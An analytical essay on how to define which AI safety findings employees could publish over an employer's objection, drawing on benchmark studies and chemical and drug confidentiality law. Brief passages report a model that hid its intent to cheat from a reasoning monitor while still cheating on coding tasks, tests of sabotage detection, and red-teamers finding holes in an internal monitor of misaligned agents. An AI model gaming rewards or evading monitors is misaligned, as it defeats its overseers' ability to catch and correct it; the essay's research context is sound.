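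*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, passed peer review and was published in March 2021. This suggests it met the ordinary academic standard, but it doesn't show why Google objected. The managers may have thought the paper was one-sided and also disliked its message, since Google was building the kind of model it criticised.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on the safety of young people in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his superiors had ordered the recording and notes deleted. Meta called the allegations nonsense built on selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on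 subjects including youth safety since the start of 2022. It also said privacy rules require it to delete data about children under 13 if it was collected without a parent's consent.

Two months later, a court filing by school districts and other plaintiffs described a 2020 experiment called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the plaintiffs, Meta ended the work and blamed the result on negative media coverage, although some of its own researchers thought the finding was sound. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped because the method was flawed. That objection has some merit, because people who give up Facebook for a study may report feeling better because they expect to. The experiment, as the filing describes it, also covered Facebook users in general, so it provides little evidence about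 children in particular. In the case of the German interview, Meta's explanation would make the deletion lawful, but it would not account for a failure to follow up the boy's story in some other way.

### Which scope covers which dispute

| Dispute | Catastrophic harm only | Adds injury to users | Adds serious effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's economic research | No | No | Yes for jobs and the environment; doubtful for who uses ChatGPT |
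| DeepMind's blocked papers | Only if a flaw could lead to catastrophe | Only if a flaw could lead to injury | Partly; a low score in mathematics would not count |
| *Stochastic Parrots* | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| Meta's research on young users | No | Yes | Yes |

The narrow scope leaves out three of the four disputes, and it would cover the DeepMind papers only if one of them described a far more serious flaw than anyone has reported. The middle scope clearly adds only the Meta case. It adds very little of *Stochastic Parrots*, since a wrongful arrest is a serious harm but not necessarily an injury, and the energy used in training doesn't injure any particular user. Even under the widest scope, the Meta case is partly an analogy, because virtual reality headsets and social networks are not frontier AI models. A right limited to research on such models would exclude most of the Meta research,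 regardless of the harms it described.

Four cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Journalists can explain a buried study of teenagers more easily than a buried study of model internals, and an employee who knows about a weapons risk may have stronger reasons to stay silent. Some disputes are closer to the narrow scope. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers say they had raised concerns about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

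A broader definition of protected findings would not have protected all of the research either. Some of the OpenAI projects may have ended before producing a finding to publish. Project Mercury produced a first result, but Meta called off further work that might have answered the objection to the project's method. A company that expects an unwelcome answer can decline to fund the research. No definition of harm prevents that, although a right to publish partial results, with their limits stated, would make it less effective.

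### A model that is less safe than a rival's

The hardest product finding to classify is a comparison. Suppose a researcher runs the same 400 test conversations about self-harm on her company's chatbot and on a competitor's. Her company's model gives dangerous advice in 12 per cent of them and the competitor's in 3 per cent (the numbers are invented), a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. Both a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils and the competitor's sales staff would want to know about it.

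Her employer might offer to let her publish the 12 per cent figure without the competitor's 3 per cent. That would be much less embarrassing for the company, but readers couldn't tell whether 12 per cent was a poor result or the best anyone can do at present. The competitor's figure shows that a lower rate is possible, so the comparison is itself evidence about how well a safeguard could work.

A right to publish safety findings can't exclude results because they damage sales, but it can depend on what the researcher measured. If she tested two models for dangerous advice, her result is covered even if a competitor quotes it in advertisements, whereas a comparison of how well they write code isn't covered, even if the public is interested in the ranking. The distinction matters for the reported DeepMind papers because "weaker performance" could mean either kind of result.

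Some measurements are hard to classify as either safety findings or product findings. Lower accuracy on medical questions is a performance problem, but a patient who follows a wrong answer about insulin may end up in hospital. Under the middle scope, the researcher would have a good claim to protection if her test recorded errors that could injure someone. Her claim would be much weaker if she had only a general medical exam score, because many of the wrong answers might be harmless.

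Comparisons are also easy to get wrong. The competitor may have changed its model since the test, or the researcher may have tested her own company's model without the filters that customers get. A drafter could require her to publish the dates, versions and settings, and to give both companies a short time to correct factual errors. This would be a small burden on her, and it would help most where a company hasn't published its own tests. By April 2025, for example, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety document it had promised (Fortune, 2025), so outsiders had little official information for comparison.

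The ChatGPT paper that DeepMind reportedly blocked suggests that a company may also hold back findings that a rival's model is worse, even though it would usually want to publish them. Companies may prefer a truce in which neither publishes the other's flaws, which harms the users of both products. A publication right should therefore cover comparisons whichever company's model does worse.

### Ordinary criticism and harms already occurring

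The main objection to the widest scope is that it would turn ordinary criticism of a product into protected safety research. Almost any fact about a product with hundreds of millions of users has some effect on society. The gender gap in ChatGPT use matters to anyone who studies inequality, but it is also the sort of customer data that any company keeps private. OpenAI's result on revenue per employee is also the sort of data companies keep private, and few people would call it a safety finding. But an economist could argue that it bears on a possible investment bubble, which would be a serious effect on society, and could then publish the table even if the company objected.

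If every study of social effects could be published without their consent, frontier developers might also stop commissioning such studies. The law increasingly pushes these companies to test for catastrophic risks, but almost nothing obliges them to employ economists. Losing their research would matter because they hold usage data that universities lack, and academic work on the economics of AI is still comparatively scarce, as Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports. The same article quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu's hope that AI companies do not want economists merely to promote their views. If he is right to worry, some of the research that a wide scope of protection might discourage would have had little value anyway.

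A frontier developer can publish unwelcome findings about its own products and stay in business. Anthropic has voluntarily published evidence that some users regretted decisions they had delegated to its Claude model, and that junior engineers who used its coding tool finished tasks not much faster and understood the work less well. Saunders points out that publishing bad results is partly a strategy for building the company's brand.

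Defenders of a wider scope reply that the narrow one excludes findings about injuries that are happening now, even though it protects warnings about events that have not happened. About 200 million people a week were using ChatGPT for health questions at the start of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores* (2026). If the advice injured one in 10,000 of them (another invented rate), it would injure 20,000 people a week. A researcher who discovered this would have no right to publish it under the narrow scope, because no single event would be catastrophic.

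This reply strongly supports the middle scope but is a weaker argument for the widest one, because injuries to users don't show that research on employment or energy needs the same protection. The better argument for including those subjects is that publishing research on them is seldom dangerous. A forecast of job losses doesn't help anyone build a weapon, but a paper on how a model's nerve-agent filter fails might. The narrow scope therefore covers the findings whose details are most dangerous to publish, and excludes many whose publication would threaten little more than the company's revenue and reputation.

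A drafter who accepts that argument still needs something narrower than "any serious effect on society". A list of specific harms would work better, and could include large-scale job losses, unlawful discrimination, interference with elections, and environmental damage above a stated amount. It would cover Cunningham's subject and much of *Stochastic Parrots* while letting the company keep most customer statistics confidential. But the list would quickly become outdated, and a researcher who found a harm nobody had thought to list would still need her employer's permission to disclose it.

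## Telling safety findings from capability findings

Deciding which harms to cover will not fully separate safety findings from capability findings, because some findings are both, as in the study of the Welsh loophole. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, accept that safety and capabilities research have no clear boundary and that some work may belong to both. A publication right still needs a boundary, which the drafter could base on the paper's topic, the author's purpose, the effect of publishing the result, or a closed list of qualifying types of result.

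### The topic of the paper

A finding qualifies under a topic test if the paper is about a recognised safety subject, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). Reviewers can apply the test quickly because they can usually tell the subject from the title and abstract.

Delaney and colleagues sorted papers in much this way. They collected work that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on their websites between January 2022 and July 2024, along with papers from the same period whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept the papers relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, and put each of the remaining 80 in the category that fitted it best. The largest categories were human feedback, with 31 papers, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model),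 with 19. Ten papers were about robustness, nine were about safety evaluations, and the other 11 were in smaller categories.

The count was fragile. An earlier version, which IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* summarises, had only 61 papers because a fault in the code left some out. Delaney and colleagues also changed some of their categories after checking them with a language model. When Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the study on the forum LessWrong, in *IAPS*, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy commented that it missed about half of Google DeepMind's output in his field and mislabelled a paper. A similar project, *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, stalled largely because its author expected that it would be hard to find people to score the papers.

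*Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of papers: 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It also uses a wider category, "AI governance research", which includes technical and applied work on reliability as well as safety. A paper on making a chatbot's answers about train times more consistent might count as reliability research, but Delaney and colleagues would probably have excluded it because it has nothing to do with large-scale risk.

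Before relying on a topic test, a drafter could check how often two people sort the same papers the same way. The raw percentage would overstate the test's reliability because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two reviewers each classify 80 of 100 papers as safety research, and they agree on 86. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 14 papers they disagree on are probably the kind that a company and a researcher would dispute.

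A topic test also protects work that keeps the name of a safety topic after its aim has changed. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. But *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers increasingly use the term for work on improving models' mathematics, so a company's new way of teaching a model algebra might qualify for protection. The paper also describes "safety by association", in which anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is labelled safety work by default.

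The test can also miss safety findings. For example, an engineer might write a paper on making servers faster that includes a measurement showing that the nerve-agent filter switches off under heavy load. Nothing in the title or abstract would identify it as a safety paper.

### The author's purpose

A purpose test would protect a finding if its author meant to prevent harm. The immunity in American trade-secret law already depends partly on why a person reveals the secret.

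A test based on why the engineer did the research would exclude her, because she was not looking for safety problems. A test based on why she wants to publish would protect her, but also anyone else who can claim a good motive. Ren and colleagues point out that companies already present capability gains as safety progress to look responsible, and that researchers have reason to describe their work as safety research when they apply for grants. A right to publish over an employer's objection would give researchers another reason to describe it that way.

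A purpose test can also give the wrong result when an author is sincere. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) consider research teams who might argue that their motives are the purest and that they must therefore build powerful AI before anyone else does. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that a lasting lead is highly doubtful, and that putting the same resources into safety research may reduce the risk more. Someone else might just as sincerely believe that AI is safest when no company leads, and so publish her employer's best training recipe. She would pass a purpose test, while a colleague who reveals a broken filter out of spite would fail it, even though his motive doesn't make the finding less useful to the public.

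### The effect of publishing

Under an effect test, a finding would count as protected if publishing it does more to prevent harm than to help anyone build a more capable model. Unlike a test of topic or purpose, this test depends on what readers could do with the paper.

Hendrycks and Mazeika set out an early version of the comparison. They imagine a researcher who starts with model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both have the better score, but B has the same general ability as A, while C is also more capable, a side effect they call a "capabilities externality". C's effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more capable model may avoid some accidents but do more damage if someone misuses it. They recommend that researchers measure a new method's effect on both general ability and safety, and try to improve the balance between the two.

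Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, later turned the idea into a calculation to find out which safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure safety and which mostly measure how capable a model is. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.

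A technique called principal component analysis then finds a set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win. This set of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and a model's weighted total is its capability score:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

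For the chat models, this single number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation across the twelve benchmarks. Scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, the most capable model in the sample, to −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen 1.5.

Next, Ren and colleagues took each safety benchmark, arranged its scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model, and compared them with the capability scores:

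capabilities correlation = corr(capability score, safety benchmark score), across models

They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the models rank in capability and in safety. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

An invented example with five models and only two capability benchmarks shows the arithmetic. All the figures except the capability scores are percentages.

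| Model | Mathematics | General knowledge | Capability score | Myths avoided | Jailbreaks resisted | Weapons questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.87 | 35 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.58 | 42 | 82 | 62 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.50 | 40 | 45 | 58 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.79 | 55 | 71 | 45 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 2.15 | 61 | 52 | 33 |

The mathematics scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 24.5, so model E's 90 becomes (90 − 50) ÷ 24.5 = 1.63. Its 80 in general knowledge becomes 1.41 in the same way. When there are only two benchmarks and they rise together, their weights are always equal, at 1/√2 (about 0.707) each. Model E's capability score is therefore 0.707 × 1.63 + 0.707 × 1.41 = 2.15.

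When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the test of myths, the models rank in the same order as on capability, except that B and C are swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is −0.3. For weapons questions, the order is reversed, so the sum is 40 and the correlation is −1.

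In this example, the test of myths mostly measures capability, and the jailbreak test measures something else. But five models are too few for a firm conclusion, because randomly shuffled ranks would give a correlation of 0.9 or more about once in 24 attempts.

### Which benchmarks came out high and low

Ren and colleagues judged what counts as a high correlation by looking at the average correlation among capability benchmarks, which was 67.5 per cent. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly is hardly distinct from a test of general ability. They counted anything below 40 per cent as low. By these standards, about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

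| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little social stereotyping | 28.5% |
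| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacks knowledge that could help with chemical weapons | −81.1% |

These results would have been hard to guess. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that teaching models lasting moral values would have fewer side effects on capability than teaching them users' preferences about particular tasks. But ETHICS, a benchmark Hendrycks helped create, turned out to be among the benchmarks most closely tied to capability. This is probably because ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, whereas the sycophancy benchmark tests how a model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues draw this distinction too, but warn against relying on it without measuring.

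The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is in effect the sum of two parts:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence, p is the share of its answers at that confidence that are right, and E is the average. The first part is the calibration error, and the second depends on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.0475 if it is always 95 per cent confident and 0.25 if it is always 50 per cent confident (lower is better). Across the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, while a measure based on the first part alone had a correlation of 20.1 per cent. In a dispute over whether a calibration paper is a safety finding, the researcher would cite the measure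 based on calibration error alone, and the company would cite the Brier score to argue that the paper is about capability.

### What the correlations cannot settle

Ren and colleagues' method classifies benchmarks, but a publication right has to classify individual findings. The method relies on correlations across many models, and the researcher who found the Welsh loophole has tested only one. She could argue that resistance to jailbreaks has little to do with general capability, but that supports her claim only by analogy.

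The method also measures only whether more capable models tend to score better, not whether publishing a result would help a competitor. Scores on TruthfulQA are closely correlated with capability, but a researcher who reports that her company's model repeats medical myths in 30 per cent of its answers does not help competitors train their own models.

Some results are worrying because they correlate with capability. In the sample, the more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic. If that pattern continued, the next model would be more likely to agree with a patient who had misdiagnosed himself. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would usually have a correlation near zero.

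The results also depend on which models are in the sample. All 26 date from 2024 or earlier, and eight are different sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5. ANLI, a test of reasoning about language, contains examples chosen because they fooled the best models of the time. In the 2024 sample, its correlation with capability was 81.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend reassessing benchmarks regularly as training techniques change. Regular reassessment would be awkward for a definition written into a statute or a contract.

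*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how quickly AI systems improve at safety research tasks and at capabilities research tasks, and asking staff on different teams how much AI speeds up their work. The results could show whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities research, but they would not show which of the two a particular paper belongs to.

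To apply an effect test to a paper, someone has to judge whether competitors already know its contents and predict what they would do with it. A company cannot see its rivals' unpublished research, and its employees are unlikely to know more than it does. The prediction may also have to cover many years, as the history of human-feedback training shows.

### Human-feedback training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to give more of the kind they like. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but Delaney and colleagues note that it also makes AI systems more likely to respond helpfully to users. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that people prefer smarter models. Training that rewards better summaries and code produces a better product.

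A topic test would protect the whole field, which makes up 39 per cent of the papers that Delaney and colleagues collected. A purpose test would have protected the early papers. An effect test would have required an adjudicator to foresee that a method for making models behave as people want would also help companies sell those models.

Individual results are easier to classify. Suppose one paper shows that people tend to reward flattery, so that a model learns to praise a bad business plan. Another shows how to get equally good answers from a tenth as many human judgements. The flattery result is a warning about a harm, and the company could reasonably want to keep the more efficient method to itself.

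Some results are harder to divide. In one variant of the technique, an AI system judges the answers against a written set of principles. This saves money by reducing the need for human judges, and it may also help people supervise models whose work they can't fully check. A paper that reports how well the AI judge detects dangerous answers would be about both a safeguard and a cheaper way of training. A drafter could protect disclosure of the error rates and let the company keep the training procedure confidential, although the error rates would mean little to readers who didn't know roughly how the judge worked.

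### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people can understand. Delaney and colleagues consider this research relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some work on robustness, which could show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. But a paper may help a competitor even if it doesn't help attackers.

The same finding can improve safety or capability, depending on who uses it. Suppose a researcher discovers that her company's model stores most of its knowledge of chemistry in one small group of components. A safety team might use this to remove what the model knows about nerve agents, while product engineers might use it to design a smaller model that is just as good at chemistry.

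Ren and colleagues left out transparency research because it lacked well-established benchmarks, so their correlations don't cover interpretability. Interpretability was the second-largest category in Delaney and colleagues' collection, and if Conmy is right, the true number of interpretability papers was even larger. Anyone applying an effect test would therefore have to rely on opinion for a large share of the safety papers these companies publish.

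A drafter could protect disclosure of what happens inside the model but not of any design based on it. This gives the company some protection, because turning the description into a better model may take months of work. It protects the company less when the improvement is obvious from the description, and a competitor with good engineers will find more improvements obvious than an adjudicator will.

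### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Dangerous-capability evaluations necessarily measure capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluates their "autonomous capabilities", according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The ability to plan and complete a long task alone makes a model attractive to customers, but it is also evidence of how much the model could do if it escaped control.

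WMDP, the weapons benchmark in Ren and colleagues' study, shows how misleading a simple rule would be. It tests knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Ren and colleagues reversed the scale so that a higher score would mean a safer model, and the biology part then had a correlation of −87.5 per cent with capability. Without the reversal, the correlation is 87.5 per cent, which is stronger than for eight of the twelve ordinary benchmarks they used to calculate the capability score.

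Ren and colleagues welcome the negative correlation because it means a company cannot make its model look safer on this benchmark just by making it more capable. But a publication right that excluded every measurement of capability would exclude some of the clearest warnings about weapons. The definition has to allow a capability finding to count as a safety finding too if the capability is dangerous.

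An evaluation score would seldom help a competitor. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results on tests of AI research ability voluntarily, for marketing and recruitment, and perhaps to omit weak ones. The method used to obtain the score may help a competitor more. Evaluators often try several scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A scaffold that makes a model better at planning a cyberattack may also make it better at ordinary programming. A drafter could protect disclosure of the score and a general description of the test without protecting disclosure of the scaffold's code.

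### A closed list of results

A closed list would replace these general tests with named types of result. METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) is a possible starting point. It covers areas for transparency about risk and "specific technical questions that a frontier AI developer could answer". The proposal is about disclosure by companies, but a list of questions would also suit a right for individual researchers to disclose findings, because each question would cover any answer to it.

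Chan and colleagues offer a more detailed list for one subject, the use of AI to automate AI research. They propose 14 metrics, explain what each would show and how it could mislead, and rate how sensitive most of the information is. Automating AI research could speed up the development of dangerous models and leave people less able to check the work. Frontier developers already report on it to some extent, and in November 2026 METR reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report.

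The sensitivity ratings would help a drafter choose which measurements employees may publish. Chan and colleagues rate performance on tests of AI research tasks as low in sensitivity. They rate tests of whether a company's monitoring catches deliberate sabotage by an AI system as low to moderate, and records of real sabotage attempts as moderate to high. They rate a survey of how far AI influences major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, as high because it would reveal the company's strategy. For the survey and the sabotage records, they suggest that governments develop systems for confidential reporting. A measurement's importance for safety is therefore not enough to put it on a list of things any employee may publish.

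Entries have to be worded precisely. One of the 14 metrics, for example, is the yearly percentage reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If someone discloses that a company's figure is 50 per cent, outsiders learn that AI is advancing quickly there and competitors learn that they may be falling behind, but neither group learns how the company did it. An entry for "the yearly percentage reduction" would protect disclosure of the number alone, while one for "research on computing efficiency" would also cover the training recipe.

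Precise wording doesn't remove every dispute. Chan and colleagues admit that it is hard to define an attempt by an AI system to subvert research. If a model deletes the record of a failed test, it may be hiding the failure, or it may have misunderstood an instruction to tidy up. The company could argue that this was an ordinary error, which the list doesn't cover.

A closed list of results, like a list of harms, leaves out whatever its drafters haven't thought of. Delaney and colleagues had a category for ways of keeping an AI system under control even if it is working against its developer, and they found no company papers in it up to July 2024. A list based on what companies were publishing at the time would have omitted that category, which has since become important. By October 2026, METR had reported that one of its staff and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,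 spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Under such a list, an OpenAI employee who discovered the same weaknesses would have had no right to publish them.

A list works better for measurements, such as a safeguard's failure rate, than for methods, because a drafter can't list a method that doesn't exist yet. For new methods, the rule could compare the gain in safety with the gain in general capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Suppose a new kind of training cuts successful jailbreaks from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, and the model's scores on ordinary tests stay about the same. The researcher could publish the method, because competitors who copied it would get a safer model but not a more capable one. Human-feedback training would probably fail this test, because it made chatbots more capable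 as well as less likely to insult their users.

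## Safety findings that contain trade secrets

Even a result that clearly counts as a safety finding can be a trade secret. The failure rate of a nerve-agent filter, for example, has some commercial value while competitors don't know it, so it might well be a trade secret under xAI's broad view of its own secrets. A right to publish would protect very little if companies could override it just by claiming secrecy, but a right that ignored secrecy would let researchers publish a model's full design along with its faults. American chemicals law has dealt with the same problem since 1976.

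### Health and safety studies of chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about their products. Section 14 of the Act generally forbids the agency to release commercially confidential information, but it makes an exception for a "health and safety study". The Act defines this as "any study of any effect of a chemical substance or mixture on health" or on the environment. The definition includes the underlying information as well as the conclusions, and it covers studies of workers' exposure to chemicals. Because it covers "any effect", a study qualifies even if its findings are reassuring.

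Under the U.S. Code, the agency can disclose any such study that a company has submitted under the Act if the chemical is on the market or the law requires the company to test it or notify the agency about it. If someone requests the study under freedom of information law, the agency can't withhold it as commercially confidential.

Two kinds of information in a study stay confidential: anything that discloses the processes used to make the chemical, and the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. Suppose a study finds that a paint stripper damages the livers of rats. The agency can release the doses, the number of rats and what the pathologist saw. It can't release the temperature at which the company makes the main solvent, or the fact that this solvent makes up 62 per cent of the product.

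This division works well when people can understand the effect without knowing the process, but sometimes the process is what causes the effect. Manufacturers of the herbicide 2,4,5-T produced dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant, when one step of the process got too hot. A study of the product would reveal the dioxin, but the exception for processes would cover the temperature, which another manufacturer would need to know to avoid the same mistake.

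The Act therefore requires the EPA to disclose even confidential information if it determines, without considering costs, that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk. In an emergency, the agency must also give confidential information to doctors and first responders who ask for it and reasonably believe they need it. If the agency bans a chemical, the law presumes that information about it no longer deserves protection.

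The Act regulates what an agency does with studies it has received. It doesn't give chemists a right to publish, and a study that a company never submits can remain unpublished. A drafter could still use the same definition and exceptions to write a publication right.

### The fight over chemical names

A toxicity study is of little use to the public if the chemical's name is secret. But disclosing the name may save a competitor years of trial and error, for example by revealing which compound makes a detergent work in cold water.

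In 2010 the EPA announced that it would review confidentiality claims for chemical names in health and safety studies. It expected to reject them unless the name revealed a process or the proportions of a mixture. Duvall and Franz (2018) made the industry's case against this policy, arguing that the agency had misread section 14, that a formulation's composition can be especially valuable to a small business, and that disclosure might discourage innovation, including the development of greener chemicals.

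There is good evidence that companies claimed secrecy too freely. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95 per cent of companies' notices about new chemicals contained some information they claimed was confidential. Challenging a claim took so much staff time that the EPA challenged only about 14 a year, mainly over health and safety studies. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged, but the EPA probably picked claims that looked weak, so the withdrawals don't show that most of the others were unfounded. In 2009 the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, examined studies that companies had submitted that year as evidence of a substantial risk, and found that companies had concealed the chemical's name in more than half of them.

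The EPA had complained of excessive confidentiality claims since at least 1990, according to *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*. The agency argued that these claims kept data on specific toxic chemicals from the public and prevented the agency from sharing information with other countries.

The rule on health and safety studies was already in the U.S. Code before Congress reformed the Act in 2016. The reform mainly made secrecy harder to claim. A company official must now certify that the company has protected the information and has a reasonable basis to believe both that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm and that others could not easily discover the information by reverse engineering. Most claims also need supporting evidence and expire after ten years unless the company renews them, although details of processes and mixtures are exempt from both rules.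 The EPA must review within 90 days nearly all claims about chemical names and at least a quarter of the other claims that need evidence.

A company that keeps a chemical's name secret must provide a "structurally descriptive generic name" that the agency can publish. The name must describe the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable without revealing the confidential features, so that toxicologists can at least tell what family the substance belongs to.

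The reform didn't end disputes over what companies can keep secret. Congress amended the exception for processes to mention formulas and molecular structures, but the exception protects a formula only if the formula discloses a process, and companies and campaigners can still dispute whether it does. In 2019 a federal appeals court found that the EPA had wrongly left out questions about reverse engineering when it asked companies to justify keeping chemical names secret. In 2021 The Intercept reported that the agency had received at least 1,240 reports of substantial risk since the start of 2019 and had put only one in its public database. The EPA blamed a lack of resources and later resumed publication. A researcher with a publication right wouldn't have to wait for an agency to post her study, but her company would have the same incentive as chemical companies to claim too much as secret.

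### Pesticides and medicines in Europe

European courts have gone further than the American statute by treating a study's methods as part of what the public may see. The leading cases concern glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to be. Anthony Tweedale asked EFSA for two studies used in setting the acceptable daily intake. Four members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala, asked for unpublished cancer studies. EFSA released some raw data and tables of findings but withheld other parts, including the methods and the discussion of results, partly to protect the companies' commercial interests.

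In *Tweedale v EFSA* and *Hautala and Others v EFSA*, both decided in March 2019, the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusals to release glyphosate studies. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information that "relates to emissions into the environment". The court reasoned that glyphosate's release is not hypothetical, because farmers spray it on fields, and that information about emissions includes information about their effects. Commercial interests therefore could not justify withholding such studies, and EFSA could not defend its refusals by arguing that the raw data were enough for outsiders to check its conclusion.

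A reform of EU food law later that year required EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit. A company may ask to keep certain information confidential, including the manufacturing process and the product's exact composition, but both have an exception for information relevant to assessing safety. The dioxin temperature would have a good chance of qualifying for that exception. Under the American rule for studies, by contrast, a process stays secret even when it causes the danger, unless the EPA uses its override.

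Medicines have no equivalent of the rule on emissions, so secrecy depends more on what the company can prove. PTC Therapeutics sells Translarna, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. When another drug company asked the European Medicines Agency for a clinical trial report on the drug, the agency decided to release it with some passages blacked out, such as batch numbers and discussions with the US regulator. PTC wanted the entire report withheld, arguing that clinical reports should be presumed confidential.

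In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. A company has to explain specifically how disclosing particular material would harm its commercial interests, and the harm has to be reasonably foreseeable. Saying that a competitor would find the report useful as a guide isn't enough. The court ruled against the advice of its advocate general, who had favoured a presumption of confidentiality.

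Drug companies can tolerate such disclosure partly because, for several years after a medicine's approval, EU law prevents competitors who read the report from relying on the original company's trial data to get a generic version approved. AI companies have no similar protection. If a researcher publishes a training method, competitors can start using it immediately unless the company has patented it.

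### Effects and recipes in AI

An AI version of the chemicals rule might protect "any study of any effect of an AI system on people's safety, including the underlying data", except for information that discloses how the developer builds or trains the system. Many of the earlier examples would be easy to classify. The rule would protect the rate at which a filter lets through questions about nerve agents and the share of conversations in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice about self-harm. The exception would cover the code of a scaffold and a way of training models for half the usual cost.

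The rule would also need to cover the model's name. A patient who reads a study reporting that "a leading chatbot" gives bad advice about insulin can't tell whether to stop using hers. For a released model, it is hard to see what legitimate secret the name and version number could reveal. An unreleased model is more like a new chemical, whose name a company can keep confidential before sale without giving evidence. But the chemicals rule also covers studies of new chemicals, and an AI rule should probably cover studies of unreleased models, because a model can do damage before anyone can buy it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at the time.

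A safety finding sometimes can't be fully explained without revealing a training method. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported penalising a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Suppose a researcher discovers that her company has trained its newest model with such a penalty, and that a monitor which used to catch most of the cheating now misses most of it. The penalty is part of the company's training method, and the monitor's decline is an effect of it. If she can report only the decline, other companies can't learn to avoid the penalty, and readers may wrongly conclude that the monitor was poorly made.

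The dioxin example shows that safety findings can contain trade secrets in chemistry too, but this is likely to be much more common in AI. A pure chemical has the same effect on the liver however a company makes it. A model's behaviour comes from its training and design, so an explanation of why it behaves dangerously will often describe part of how the company made it.

### A design that hides the model's reasoning

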